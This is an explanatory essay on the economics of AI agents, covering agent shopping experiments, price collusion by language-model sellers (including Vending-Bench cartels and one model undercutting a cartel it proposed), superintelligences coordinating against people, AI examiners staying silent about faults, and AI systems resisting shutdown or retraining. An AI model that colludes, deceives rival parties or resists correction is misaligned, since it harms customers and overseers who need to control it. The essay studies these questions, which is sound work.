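Participants hardly seemed to notice any of this. They rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, though 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. But these people had seen the results of all four markets side by side, which a real customer never would.

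Owners also could not make up for a weak model with tough instructions. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to sales or prices after the company adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

Even Opus made odd purchases. One participant's agent judged his taste in snowboards correctly but missed that he didn't need another, and bought him the same kind he already owned.

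The participants were volunteers who worked together, and Anthropic was testing its own products, so the price gaps may not carry over to other markets. But if owners elsewhere are equally unaware of such gaps, the market for agents will suffer from adverse selection. Owners will have little reason to pay more for a good agent, and competition between agent companies will do little to improve quality.

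### If agents take the customer's side

The hopeful case starts from how badly people shop today. In notes published in *The economics of agents* (Cowen, October 2026), Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, observes that companies can put far more thought into a sale than any customer can. The insurance offered at the end of a booking, for example, typically costs much more than an ordinary policy, and people buy it because they are tired and want to finish.

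A personal agent doesn't get tired, so it could research every purchase thoroughly. Collison expects that if everyone spent at least ten hours researching each purchase, making a better product would pay off more than it does now. Shahidi and colleagues make a similar argument about phone contracts, where many people choose a plan that doesn't suit how much they use their phones. If agents chose well, firms would earn less from customers' confusion and learn more clearly what customers want.

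Not everyone would gain. Suppose a subscription costs 10 a month to provide, but 20 of its 100 subscribers have forgotten about it and cost nothing to serve. The company breaks even at a price of 8. If agents cancel the forgotten subscriptions, the price has to rise to 10, so the forgetful save 8 each and the other 80 pay 2 more. Collison mentions this kind of subsidy and says he isn't sure who would end up better off across the whole economy.

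Agents also make markets easier to use, for example by helping people find sellers, compare terms and check that others keep their promises. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to lead to some trades that weren't worth the effort before. But they warn that everyone can end up worse off when each person uses an agent to save effort. Suppose 100 people each apply for 5 of 50 jobs, so an employer reads 10 applications on average. If agents apply for every job on each person's behalf, every employer gets 100 applications, but there are still only 50 jobs. Each person still has a reason to apply for all of them, because anyone who applies for fewer is less likely to be hired than the others.

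Sellers will respond too. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making comparison easy, but this largely didn't happen. They think firms may react to clever agents by making prices more confusing. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) examines this in a simulated market with two sellers. An AI buyer with a calculator made smaller mistakes at fixed prices. But once the sellers had adapted, consumer surplus was at least 53.06 in a disclosure-based version of the market, compared with 32.92 with the calculator. Choosing an agent for its accuracy at fixed prices can therefore leave consumers worse off.

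Collison says that much of his argument assumes agents will be on the consumer's side. He suspects that loyalty will be the winning strategy for companies that sell agents. That is plausible where customers can recognise loyalty, but Project Deal suggests that they may not even recognise a bad price. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from agents that a shopping platform provides. The platform's agent will often be cheaper and work more smoothly there, but it may steer customers towards whatever pays the platform best. Sellers can also train their own models to persuade the person or agent making the choice.

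### Who is on the list

With an autonomous agent, there is no owner whose wants could serve as a standard. Perrier's version of the first welfare theorem therefore requires somebody to assign every AI system a status before trade begins:

- A tool does what its technology determines and has no welfare.
- A delegate chooses for someone else, and only that person's welfare counts.
- A self-directed system counts because it makes economic decisions of its own.
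- A welfare subject counts because of what it can experience, whether or not it makes economic decisions.

People are always on the list. Power alone doesn't earn a place, so a system could dominate a market and still count for nothing.

Under the theorem, equilibrium is then efficient for everyone on the list if several further conditions hold. Some correction, such as a charge for errors, must lead each delegate to choose what its owner would have chosen. Buyers must also be able to verify the quality and origin of what they buy. If AI-generated certificates made fakes look authentic, for example, fakes and genuine goods would sell at the same price. Perrier notes that if a condition fails, the market might still do well, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to think so.

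In a companion paper on the second welfare theorem, Perrier describes AI systems for which even a complete list isn't enough. An agent might want one thing in one setting and the opposite in another, with no single set of preferences behind its choices, so someone would have to decide which of its wants to count. A system could also change what people want. If it makes Ada crave a product and then sells it to her, she is better off by her new tastes but perhaps worse off by her old ones, so the standard for measuring the harm has changed.

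Another difficulty is that AI systems can be copied, so each person's share depends on how the copies are counted. Suppose a society divides 100 equally among ten people, who get 10 each. If 90 copies of an AI system join them and each copy counts separately, each person gets 1 and the copies get 90 between them. If all the copies count as one, each person gets about 9.1. The theory of markets provides no basis for choosing between these rules.

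### Humans only, or AI descendants too

Much of the work on AI agents counts only human welfare. Ely and Szentes, for example, treat an economy of self-copying machines as a disaster because people have nothing to consume. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objects to this approach because he regards favouring humans over the AI systems that descend from them as partiality.

This disagreement affects how we judge the same economy. In the earlier example, people consumed 100 units with 100 machines and nothing with 300. If only people count, moving from 300 machines to 100 is a pure gain. If the machines count too, the change may be bad for 200 of them, and it is no longer an improvement for everyone who counts. It is disputable whether the change harms them at all, since machines in that model wear out and the change only means that some successors never exist.

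Hanson's charge of partiality is hard to dismiss for anyone who thinks some AI systems could have lives worth caring about, because being made of silicon isn't obviously a better reason for exclusion than being born abroad. But partiality is not always a fault, and most people think parents may favour their own children. The charge also assumes that the excluded systems have interests, and it isn't partial to exclude something that has none, such as a dishwasher.

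A generous list also carries a practical risk, because a company that can make welfare subjects cheaply could create as many as it liked, each with a claim on what people own. A strict list carries the opposite risk, since the people who write it profit from leaving out systems that work for them. Hume's remarks on how Europeans treated the "Indians" are a reminder that people have drawn such lines to suit themselves before.

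A natural compromise is to count AI welfare at a discount, and Perrier's companion paper allows weights between 0 and 1. But Pareto efficiency does not depend on the size of a positive weight. In the earlier market, where Ada has half a unit of each good and an autonomous agent has nine and a half, a change that harms the agent is not a Pareto improvement, whether the agent's weight is 0.01 or 1. The discount matters only if weighted values are added up instead. With a weight of 0.01, the present split then scores about 1.15, and giving everything to Ada scores 100. But this calculation requires comparing Ada's satisfaction with a machine's on one scale, which economists have long been reluctant to do even between two people.

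Prices respond to spending, whether the spender is a human or an AI agent. If autonomous agents held nine-tenths of the money, most production would go to satisfying their wants, even if every human agreed that satisfying those wants was worth nothing. Anyone who wants markets to serve only people therefore has to care about what AI agents are allowed to own.

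## Do AI agents compete or collude

Even if people held all the money, they would get poor value from sellers that had stopped competing for it. Smith's butcher keeps his prices down because his customers could go to another butcher. Economists call it collusion when rivals hold prices above the competitive level, even without an agreement. The law generally punishes only agreements, so sellers that can raise prices together without one are a problem for regulators as well as customers. AI agents have done this in many recent experiments.

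### Why patient rivals don't undercut each other

Suppose Ada and Ben run the only two kiosks on a beach. A bottle of water costs each of them $1. A hundred customers a day each buy one bottle from whichever kiosk is cheaper, and they will pay up to $3. If both kiosks charge $3, each sells 50 bottles and makes a profit of $100 a day. If Ada drops her price to $2.99, she sells all 100 bottles and makes a profit of $199.

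If the kiosks opened for only one day, Ada and Ben would undercut each other until the price was about $1 and the profit was gone. But they compete every day, so Ben can charge $3 for as long as Ada does and drop to $1 for good if she cuts her price. Ada would then make $199 once and nothing afterwards. The threat is believable because once both charge $1, neither can gain by being the only one to change price.

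Suppose a dollar tomorrow is worth w dollars today to Ada, where w is between 0 and 1. Keeping the price at $3 is worth 100 + 100w + 100w² + … = 100/(1 − w) dollars to her, while cutting it is worth $199. Ada therefore keeps the high price if w is at least about 0.5. If Ben takes longer to react, she collects $199 on each day of the delay, so w must be higher for her to keep the price at $3.

| Time before Ben reacts | Smallest w at which Ada keeps the high price |
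|---|---|
| 1 hour | Almost 0 |
| 1 day | 0.50 |
| 1 week | 0.91 |
| 30 days | 0.98 |

A seller gains almost nothing from cutting its price when a rival's software checks prices every hour and can quickly respond. Careful records also make collusion easier to sustain. If Ben sells less water one afternoon, he may not know whether Ada gave secret discounts or the weather changed. Retaliating by mistake would start a needless price war, but ignoring a real cut would let her cheat. An agent that sees and remembers every price makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

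The argument shows only that a high price can last. The same threat would also keep prices at $2, or at any other level well above cost, and two kiosks that always charge $1 have no reason to change either. Ada and Ben still have to settle on a high price without discussing it, and we can't tell from theory alone whether AI agents would do that.

### Algorithms that learned to retaliate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had simple programs set prices in competition with each other. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much each price is estimated to earn in each situation. A program usually picks the price with the highest estimated earnings, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the result.

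The pricing programs ended up charging more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and then both raised their prices back to the old level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calls this pattern of punishment and return the signature of tacit collusion, or collusion without an agreement. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, and few shops could give them that much practice.

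Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) looked for the same effect in German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. Margins didn't rise at stations without a local rival, so the software probably wasn't just better at finding what drivers would pay. But the researchers couldn't see which stations used the software and had to infer it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They also couldn't check what the programs had learned.

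### Language models as pricing managers

Language models don't need the long practice because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.92.

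Prices rose well above the competitive level under both sets of instructions tested. One set told the agent to avoid anything that undermined profitability, and the firms using it earned close to monopoly profits. The other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, and its average price was lower, at 1.69. A shopkeeper could easily write either set without thinking about rivals. GPT-4's answer to a direct question was that it wouldn't help sellers collude.

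To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to early rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 0.04 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Plans to avoid price wars therefore contribute to the high prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

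Newer models behave similarly. With GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, the average price was 1.79 and profits were a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, in a small pilot with five pairs of firms. Three pairs settled into collusion within 23 rounds. The other two stayed above the monopoly price, which is worse for customers than the monopoly price itself and also reduces the firms' profits.

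Lee tested markets with four firms, where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. He used the cheapest models that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The table shows seven of the eleven combinations he tried, with 20 runs each. The third column gives average profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% the monopoly level.

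| Models running the four firms | Average price | Profit on the scale | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT firms earned less profit than they would have under competition, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Customers in this market paid the highest prices in the table, yet it would look like the most competitive one if judged by profits alone.

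In markets with two kinds of model, Gemini firms kept prices up by opening and settling at the highest price, but the competing Claude or DeepSeek firms earned more by pricing a few cents lower. A regulator that punished whichever firm had raised the price would often miss the firm that profited most.

### High prices without a threat

Retaliation doesn't explain all of this. After the first 30 rounds, the Gemini and Claude firms in Lee's markets responded to a new undercut with their own price cut only about one time in five. A rival could often have taken their customers without provoking a price cut, but few tried, since by then these models had almost stopped changing their prices.

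In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every firm stayed at 3.00, the price they had all posted in the first round. By Lee's demand formula, each earned about 0.034 a round. A firm that cut to 2.00 would have earned about 0.49 until the others reacted, and 0.20 even if they all followed at once. In their notes, the agents mistakenly described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. Trying a lower price once would have shown them the mistake.

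Programs' failure to try enough alternatives, which researchers call too little exploration, may also explain some of the results with Q-learning. Lee cites studies by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues in which this failure produced prices that only looked collusive. Customers pay the same price either way, but the remedy differs. A regulator who stopped programs from punishing each other wouldn't lower prices that resulted from too little exploration.

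Shared training can start sellers at the same high price. In all of Lee's runs, every Gemini firm opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude firm at exactly 2.50. Human sellers would normally have to talk to match prices that closely, but copies of one model need only the same instructions.

### Speculators who hold back

The same question arises in financial markets, where Hayek's argument depends on people trading on what they know. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several speculators know what an asset is worth. Suppose it trades at $100 and is worth $110. If every speculator buys heavily, the price soon approaches $110 and none of them makes much. If they all buy a little, the price stays low and they share a larger profit, but others learn less about the asset's value from its price.

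The speculators were Q-learning programs. They learned to hold back without communicating, but for different reasons in different markets. When other traders did little random trading, the price showed whether a rival had bought too much, and the programs learned to punish large price movements by trading aggressively, as Ben would punish Ada.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could learn too little from prices for such threats to work. They traded cautiously because they had wrongly learned that bold trading was less profitable. Suppose bold trading is equally likely to earn $30 or lose $10, while cautious trading always earns $8. Bold trading earns more on average, $10, but a program that gives a lot of weight to its latest result may drop it after one loss and never discover the mistake. If bold trading earns a gain first, the program continues until it has a loss.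 Cautious trading never produces a loss, so the program has no similar reason to abandon it.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the first kind of collusion "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". With moderate amounts of random trading, the programs didn't collude. He also describes a second study by the same team, of programs that can plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, these programs bought together until its price overshot that value, then sold to traders who follow rising prices, though nobody had programmed them to manipulate the market.

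Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. He has a point about blame, since nobody in the simulation meant any harm. But whatever we call it, the programs still made profits above the competitive level, at other traders' expense.

The bigger doubt is whether real markets resemble the simulation. Goldstein argues that AI agents behave the same in a laboratory as outside it, because they can't tell the difference. That may be true of a Q-learning program, but the market around it can still differ. In the collusion study, every speculator ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues reply that firms might keep to similar, basic algorithms because an upgrade by one would lead the others to upgrade too, until nobody made much profit. But firms would then face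 Ada's problem again, because a fund that expected several profitable months before its rivals caught up would be tempted to upgrade anyway.

### When the agents can talk

In the experiments so far, the sellers could communicate only through their prices, but real agents will often have email. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which models operate competing vending machines at the same location. Each model tries to finish a simulated year with the most money, and can write to, trade with and pay the others.

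A round in July 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechCrunch, quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent profit on each bottle to become the cheapest seller. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200.

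Sol's cartel fell apart much as Wiener's coalitions do, but other cartels have lasted long enough to be profitable. Futurism describes a round in which a Claude model wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" after organising a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

Some models try to collude much more often than others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the Arena to start a price-fixing scheme. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which may explain some of the difference, but the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed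 cartels less often than earlier models, though it also made less money.

These are simulations with a few sellers and a goal that rewards only money, but a firm that gave its agent the same goal could get similar behaviour. Open cartels are the easiest kind to prosecute. In the forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, model sellers sent one another messages such as "Suggest minimum of 25 USD to maximize profits. Agree?" Such messages would give an investigator very clear evidence, which would not exist if the sellers had silently arrived at the same price.

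### What makes collusion harder

More sellers make collusion harder in theory, because each gets a smaller share of the high profits while the profit from undercutting stays the same. With five kiosks on the beach instead of two, each would make $40 a day by keeping the price at $3, and the smallest w that sustains this price rises from 0.50 to 0.80. With ten kiosks, it rises to 0.90.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this and several kinds of difference between sellers, mostly with the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

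| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

Prices were close to competitive with five sellers, but they were higher with three sellers than with two. Having more sellers doesn't reliably keep a market competitive by itself, since four Claude or four Gemini firms got most of the way to monopoly profits in Lee's markets.

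Mixing the sellers' software gives equally uneven results. The German petrol stations and the pairing of a language model with a Q-learning program suggest that different systems have trouble coordinating. But a larger and a smaller language model colluded about as well as two equal ones, with the larger one leading. In Lee's experiment, mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. His market with one firm of each model looked much more competitive, but the difference was not statistically significant after he corrected for testing seven mixtures. A rule that required rivals to use different suppliers would therefore reduce collusion in some markets and increase it in others, such as the one with two Gemini and two Claude firms.

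Forcing programs to explore should help where they are stuck at high prices by accident. A Gemini firm made to try a price of 2.00 would have discovered how much it was losing by charging 3.00. Lee also cites work by Asker and colleagues, who found that prices depend on whether an algorithm learns only from the results of its own choices or also from what its other options would have earned. But Dou and colleagues found that more exploration made little difference to collusion caused by faulty learning. That collusion depended instead on how quickly the programs forgot old results, since a program that forgets fast keeps relearning the same wrong lesson. Exploration may do even less against deliberate retaliation, because a seller whose rivals punish it for trying a lower price learns to return to the higher one.

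Telling agents not to collude is easier, but the evidence conflicts on whether it works. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. Lee describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the instructions didn't.

Replacing a colluding agent disrupts the collusion but doesn't necessarily help customers. In the pilot in *Sticky Collusion*, when the researchers replaced one firm's agent with a new one, the firms stayed in the collusive price range in only 9 of 30 rounds, compared with all 30 when neither agent was replaced. But the new agents started near the highest price they were allowed to charge, so prices went up.

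### Agents that read each other's code

Ada and Ben can keep prices high only because they meet again. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that software may be able to cooperate without a second meeting. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

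Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, like those Hadfield and Koh describe, would then get 3 each. Tennenholtz proved more generally that players who read each other's programs can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents. Reading each other's programs replaces the repetition and patience that the kiosks rely on, so two sellers who met only once could hold the price at $3.

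A deal that depends on exact copying fails if one program has an extra space in its code. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a rule that tolerates differences. The program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but after about 20 steps on average, one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Against a program that always betrays, Oesterheld's program betrays 95% of the time, and the betrayer averages 1.2, much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

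Both results assume that each player runs the program it shows, but a seller could show a cooperative program and run a different one. Reading another player's program is also much less useful when the program is a large language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that even its developers can't interpret well. None of the pricing experiments gave the agents access to each other's code, so the experiments provide no evidence that today's models could make deals of this kind.

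### Would superintelligent agents leave people out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expects much more capable systems to overcome these obstacles. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. They could reason about each other's code to tell which promises were reliable. People couldn't follow that reasoning or offer code of their own, so he expects the twenty to cooperate with each other and not with us. He also thinks playing AI systems off against one another would stop working once they reached this level, which would make Brin's proposal fail.

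Ordinary bargaining theory gives the claim some support. In the voting game with Ada, Ben and Cass, two players who could rely on each other left the third with nothing, and people would be in Cass's position. But if some of the twenty were delegated agents that faithfully served people, they could bargain on people's behalf, and a deal among the twenty would include human interests. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will know how to build such agents in time, so his argument about coordination depends on his pessimism about alignment.

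Eric Drexler, who helped propose markets of programs in 1988, replied in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that collusion depends on how people set the systems up. Collusion is harder when there are many systems with different knowledge, goals and roles, and when they can't communicate freely or remember earlier tasks. For example, if one system proposed a plan and others checked it for faults, collusion would require all the checkers not to report the faults they found.

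Suppose ten examiners review a harmful plan, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. The plan gets through about 11% of the time if they decide independently, but 80% of the time if they are copies of one model that all decide alike. Drexler's case therefore depends on variety among the systems, and the identical opening prices in Lee's markets show that examiners from the same developer may vary little.

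Different goals alone are a weak safeguard against collusion. Ada and Ben gain from trade because they own different things, and AI systems that want different things could likewise find a bargain that suits them all. Drexler's point about roles is stronger. An examiner that gains only by exposing faults has no reason to stay silent unless the proposer can reward it, and the two also need a way to make and keep that bargain. People who control what the systems can say, own and remember could block both the reward and the bargain. Yudkowsky would reply that nobody can keep such controls in place against systems much cleverer than themselves, and experiments with vending machines can't show whether he is right.

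## Would powerful agents respect property and contracts

Drexler's controls on what AI systems can say, own and remember would also make it harder for them to steal. The theory of markets assumes this kind of protection. An agent that wants Ada's goods can offer her something for them or take them, and markets make people better off only if the agent gains more by trading than by taking.

### Two ways to make a living

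People can make a living by producing things for exchange or by seizing what others produce, just as a runner can win a race by running faster or by tripping an opponent. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer complains that his profession studied only production and exchange. Each way of making a living has its own technology. The techniques that help a farmer till land are quite different from those that help him capture or defend it.

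Seizing wealth needn't involve violence, and Hirshleifer includes lawsuits, strikes and the sabotage of rival firms. Production and exchange add to total wealth, while a struggle only redistributes it and uses some of it up. Even peaceful people have to divide their effort between producing wealth and protecting it, because planting a crop is pointless for someone who can't keep the harvest. AI agents could improve the means of both production and struggle, since an agent that is good at writing software may also be good at breaking into it.

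A small model in the spirit of Hirshleifer's, with invented numbers, shows what happens when nobody enforces property. Two sides own 200 units of resources in total. Side 1 spends F1 on fighting, side 2 spends F2, and they turn the rest into goods. Side 1 is stronger, so each unit it spends on fighting counts b times. Its share of all the goods is bF1/(bF1 + F2), and it ends up with

[bF1/(bF1 + F2)] × (200 − F1 − F2).

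Spending one more unit on fighting gives a side a larger share of a smaller total. Each side stops where the gain and the loss are equal:

- For side 1, F2(200 − F1 − F2) = F1(bF1 + F2).
- For side 2, bF1(200 − F1 − F2) = F2(bF1 + F2).

Dividing the first equation by the second gives F2 = √b × F1. Putting that back into either equation gives F1 + F2 = 100. So the two sides always waste half of everything, and the stronger one gets a share of √b/(1 + √b).

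| Advantage in fighting (b) | Stronger side spends on fighting | Weaker side spends on fighting | Stronger side ends with | Weaker side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33 |
| 25 | 17 | 83 | 83 | 17 |
| 100 | 9 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 1 |

A side that is a hundred times better at fighting ends up only ten times richer than the weaker side, because the weaker side fights much harder. What each side owns at the start doesn't affect the result, as long as each owns enough to supply its fighting.

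Higher productivity wouldn't reduce the share wasted. If AI let both sides make ten times as many goods from the same resources, both would be ten times richer but would still waste half.

### When the stronger side wants peace

Suppose b is 100 and the two sides could agree to a binding peace in which each keeps what it makes from its own resources. A stronger side that owned 100 would accept, since it would get 100 instead of 91. If it owned 20, it would rather fight. A powerful agent's interest in secure property therefore depends on how much it already owns, and AI systems today own nothing.

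Even the stronger agent, which has only 20 units of goods, could do better than fighting, because a fight leaves 100 units in total and peace leaves 200. If the weaker agent handed over 100 of its 180 units, the stronger would have 120 and the weaker 80, and both would be better off than after a fight, which would leave them with 91 and 9. Hirshleifer writes that "all choices take place in the shadow of conflict", and this bargain is a clear example. It looks like a voluntary contract and is a Pareto improvement on war, but the weaker agent gives up the goods under threat of attack.

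Peace is not self-enforcing either. Suppose each side owns 100 units. If either side disarms completely, the other can spend 1 unit on fighting and take the remaining 199. The weaker side can make an attack unprofitable, but only by spending about 82 of its 100 units on defence, assuming the stronger side would keep its own 100 if it didn't attack.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) argues that such a standoff, between people who seize and defend resources without a government, can settle into a fragile kind of order. This order lasts only if extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns and each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. In the example, an equally strong side that spends twice as much as its rival gets two-thirds of the goods. If shares depended on the cube of spending, it would get eight-ninths, and small advantages would matter much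 more. The survival condition is just as important for people facing powerful AI systems. If the weaker side needs an income of 20 to survive, it will die out on an income of 9.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, reaches a more hopeful result by treating each side as a group whose members have their own interests. Because each member would rather leave the fighting to the others, the balance between fighting and production can survive even when fighting is very decisive. A million copies of one AI system with a shared goal would have less reason to leave the fighting to each other, so Hirshleifer's model, in which the balance breaks down more easily, may fit them better.

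The worked example probably understates how tempting an attack would be. It assumes the weaker side can turn everything it owns into resistance, which leaves less to take. But nobody can quickly turn fields or power stations into soldiers, and a surprise attack could capture them almost undamaged.

### Law instead of shared values

Most people live in peace with stronger strangers who don't share their values. Robin Hanson thinks people could live with AI systems in the same way. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he suggests that the fear of robots with different values comes from our distant ancestors, who could keep the peace only with people they knew. Trade, contracts, law and treaties have since made peace possible among people who look, talk and act differently. AI systems would have to be similar enough to people to use these methods, but they wouldn't need the same goals.

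Hanson compares a future full of far more capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A retiree has few skills to offer, so it matters most that the locals obey the law and respect property. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he concludes that people should focus mainly on a law that everyone can accept. One reader of the post objected that if engineers can make robots value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other good values too.

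Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument from incentives. He imagines an AI system of roughly human ability whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it steals, it risks being shut down and making no more of them. It can earn money and buy paperclips openly if the law lets it own property and trade. Barnett points out that scholars of war don't usually blame war on differences in values alone. They ask why the two sides failed to reach a bargain that would have spared both the damage of fighting.

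He admits this wouldn't work for an AI system whose goal was theft itself, but he expects few systems to have such goals. He also thinks respect for property is mostly a cultural invention that people adopted because it worked, so AI agents facing similar problems could adopt it too.

A critic of Barnett's replied that most people never consider robbing their neighbours, because they care a great deal about what others think of them. The critic estimated that about 1% of people lack this concern, and that the other 99% enforce the rules against them, sometimes even when doing so hurts them. If every agent were like the 1%, the police and judges would also be looking for chances to cheat.

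The critic also replied that a bargain that avoids a war may be extortion when one side is much stronger, like the payment of 100 in the example. As the stronger side's advantage grows, the terms get worse for the weaker side.

According to the cost-benefit rule in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, a creature with the power to take people's property would do so if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the owner might produce with it. Suppose Ada could produce 40 worth of goods with her field, the field is worth 100 to an AI agent, and seizing it would cost the agent 30. By this rule, the agent would take the field, since 100 minus 30 is 70, which is more than 40.

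The agent could also buy the field. If Ada asks for 60, buying leaves it with a gain of 40, which is less than the 70 it would gain by stealing. Now suppose a court catches thieves 30% of the time and fines them 150. The expected fine is 45, so stealing leaves a gain of only 25, and the agent buys. The court protects Ada without changing the agent's goals. But this works only if the court can catch the agent and collect the fine, which becomes doubtful as agents grow stronger.

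### Contracts between people and AI systems

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, worry that present law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. The law treats an AI system as its developer's property. If the system has its own goals, the developer loses money whenever the system pursues them, so the developer has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. The system then has good reason to resist, and the state would side with the developer. Each side expects the other to attack, and each does better by attacking first.

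Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, treat people and AI systems as two players in a game. In their model, attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. People's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Without rights | AI systems attack | AI systems don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People don't attack | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

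Humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each receives a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't help much, since they already expect to be shut down.

A treaty not to fight would fail too, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also don't think that promising AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, would be enough. Every such protection requires people to give something up, so AI systems would expect people to withdraw it later.

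One proposal is to let AI systems take part in ordinary commerce by giving them the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. An AI system could then agree to invent a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it liked. If either party failed to deliver, the other could go to court, because one broken deal is small enough for a court to handle.

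The three rights depend on each other. Without property, an AI system couldn't keep what it earned. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused. Foreign merchants couldn't recover what they had lent to the accused merchants, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants.

In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade. If the two sides keep trading instead, each has earned 5,001 after 1,667 deals.

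| With contract rights | AI systems attack | AI systems trade |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trade is now the best reply to trade. Salib and Goldstein call cooperation the dominant strategy, but their payoffs don't support this, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking and getting 1,000 than by trading and getting nothing. Both peace and war are equilibria, and which one occurs could depend on how much each side fears an attack. If all future trade is worth 5,100 to each side, a side should strike first whenever it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the other will attack. If trade is worth 10,000, it should keep trading until that chance reaches about 83%. So trade has to be much better than conquest to keep nervous parties at peace.

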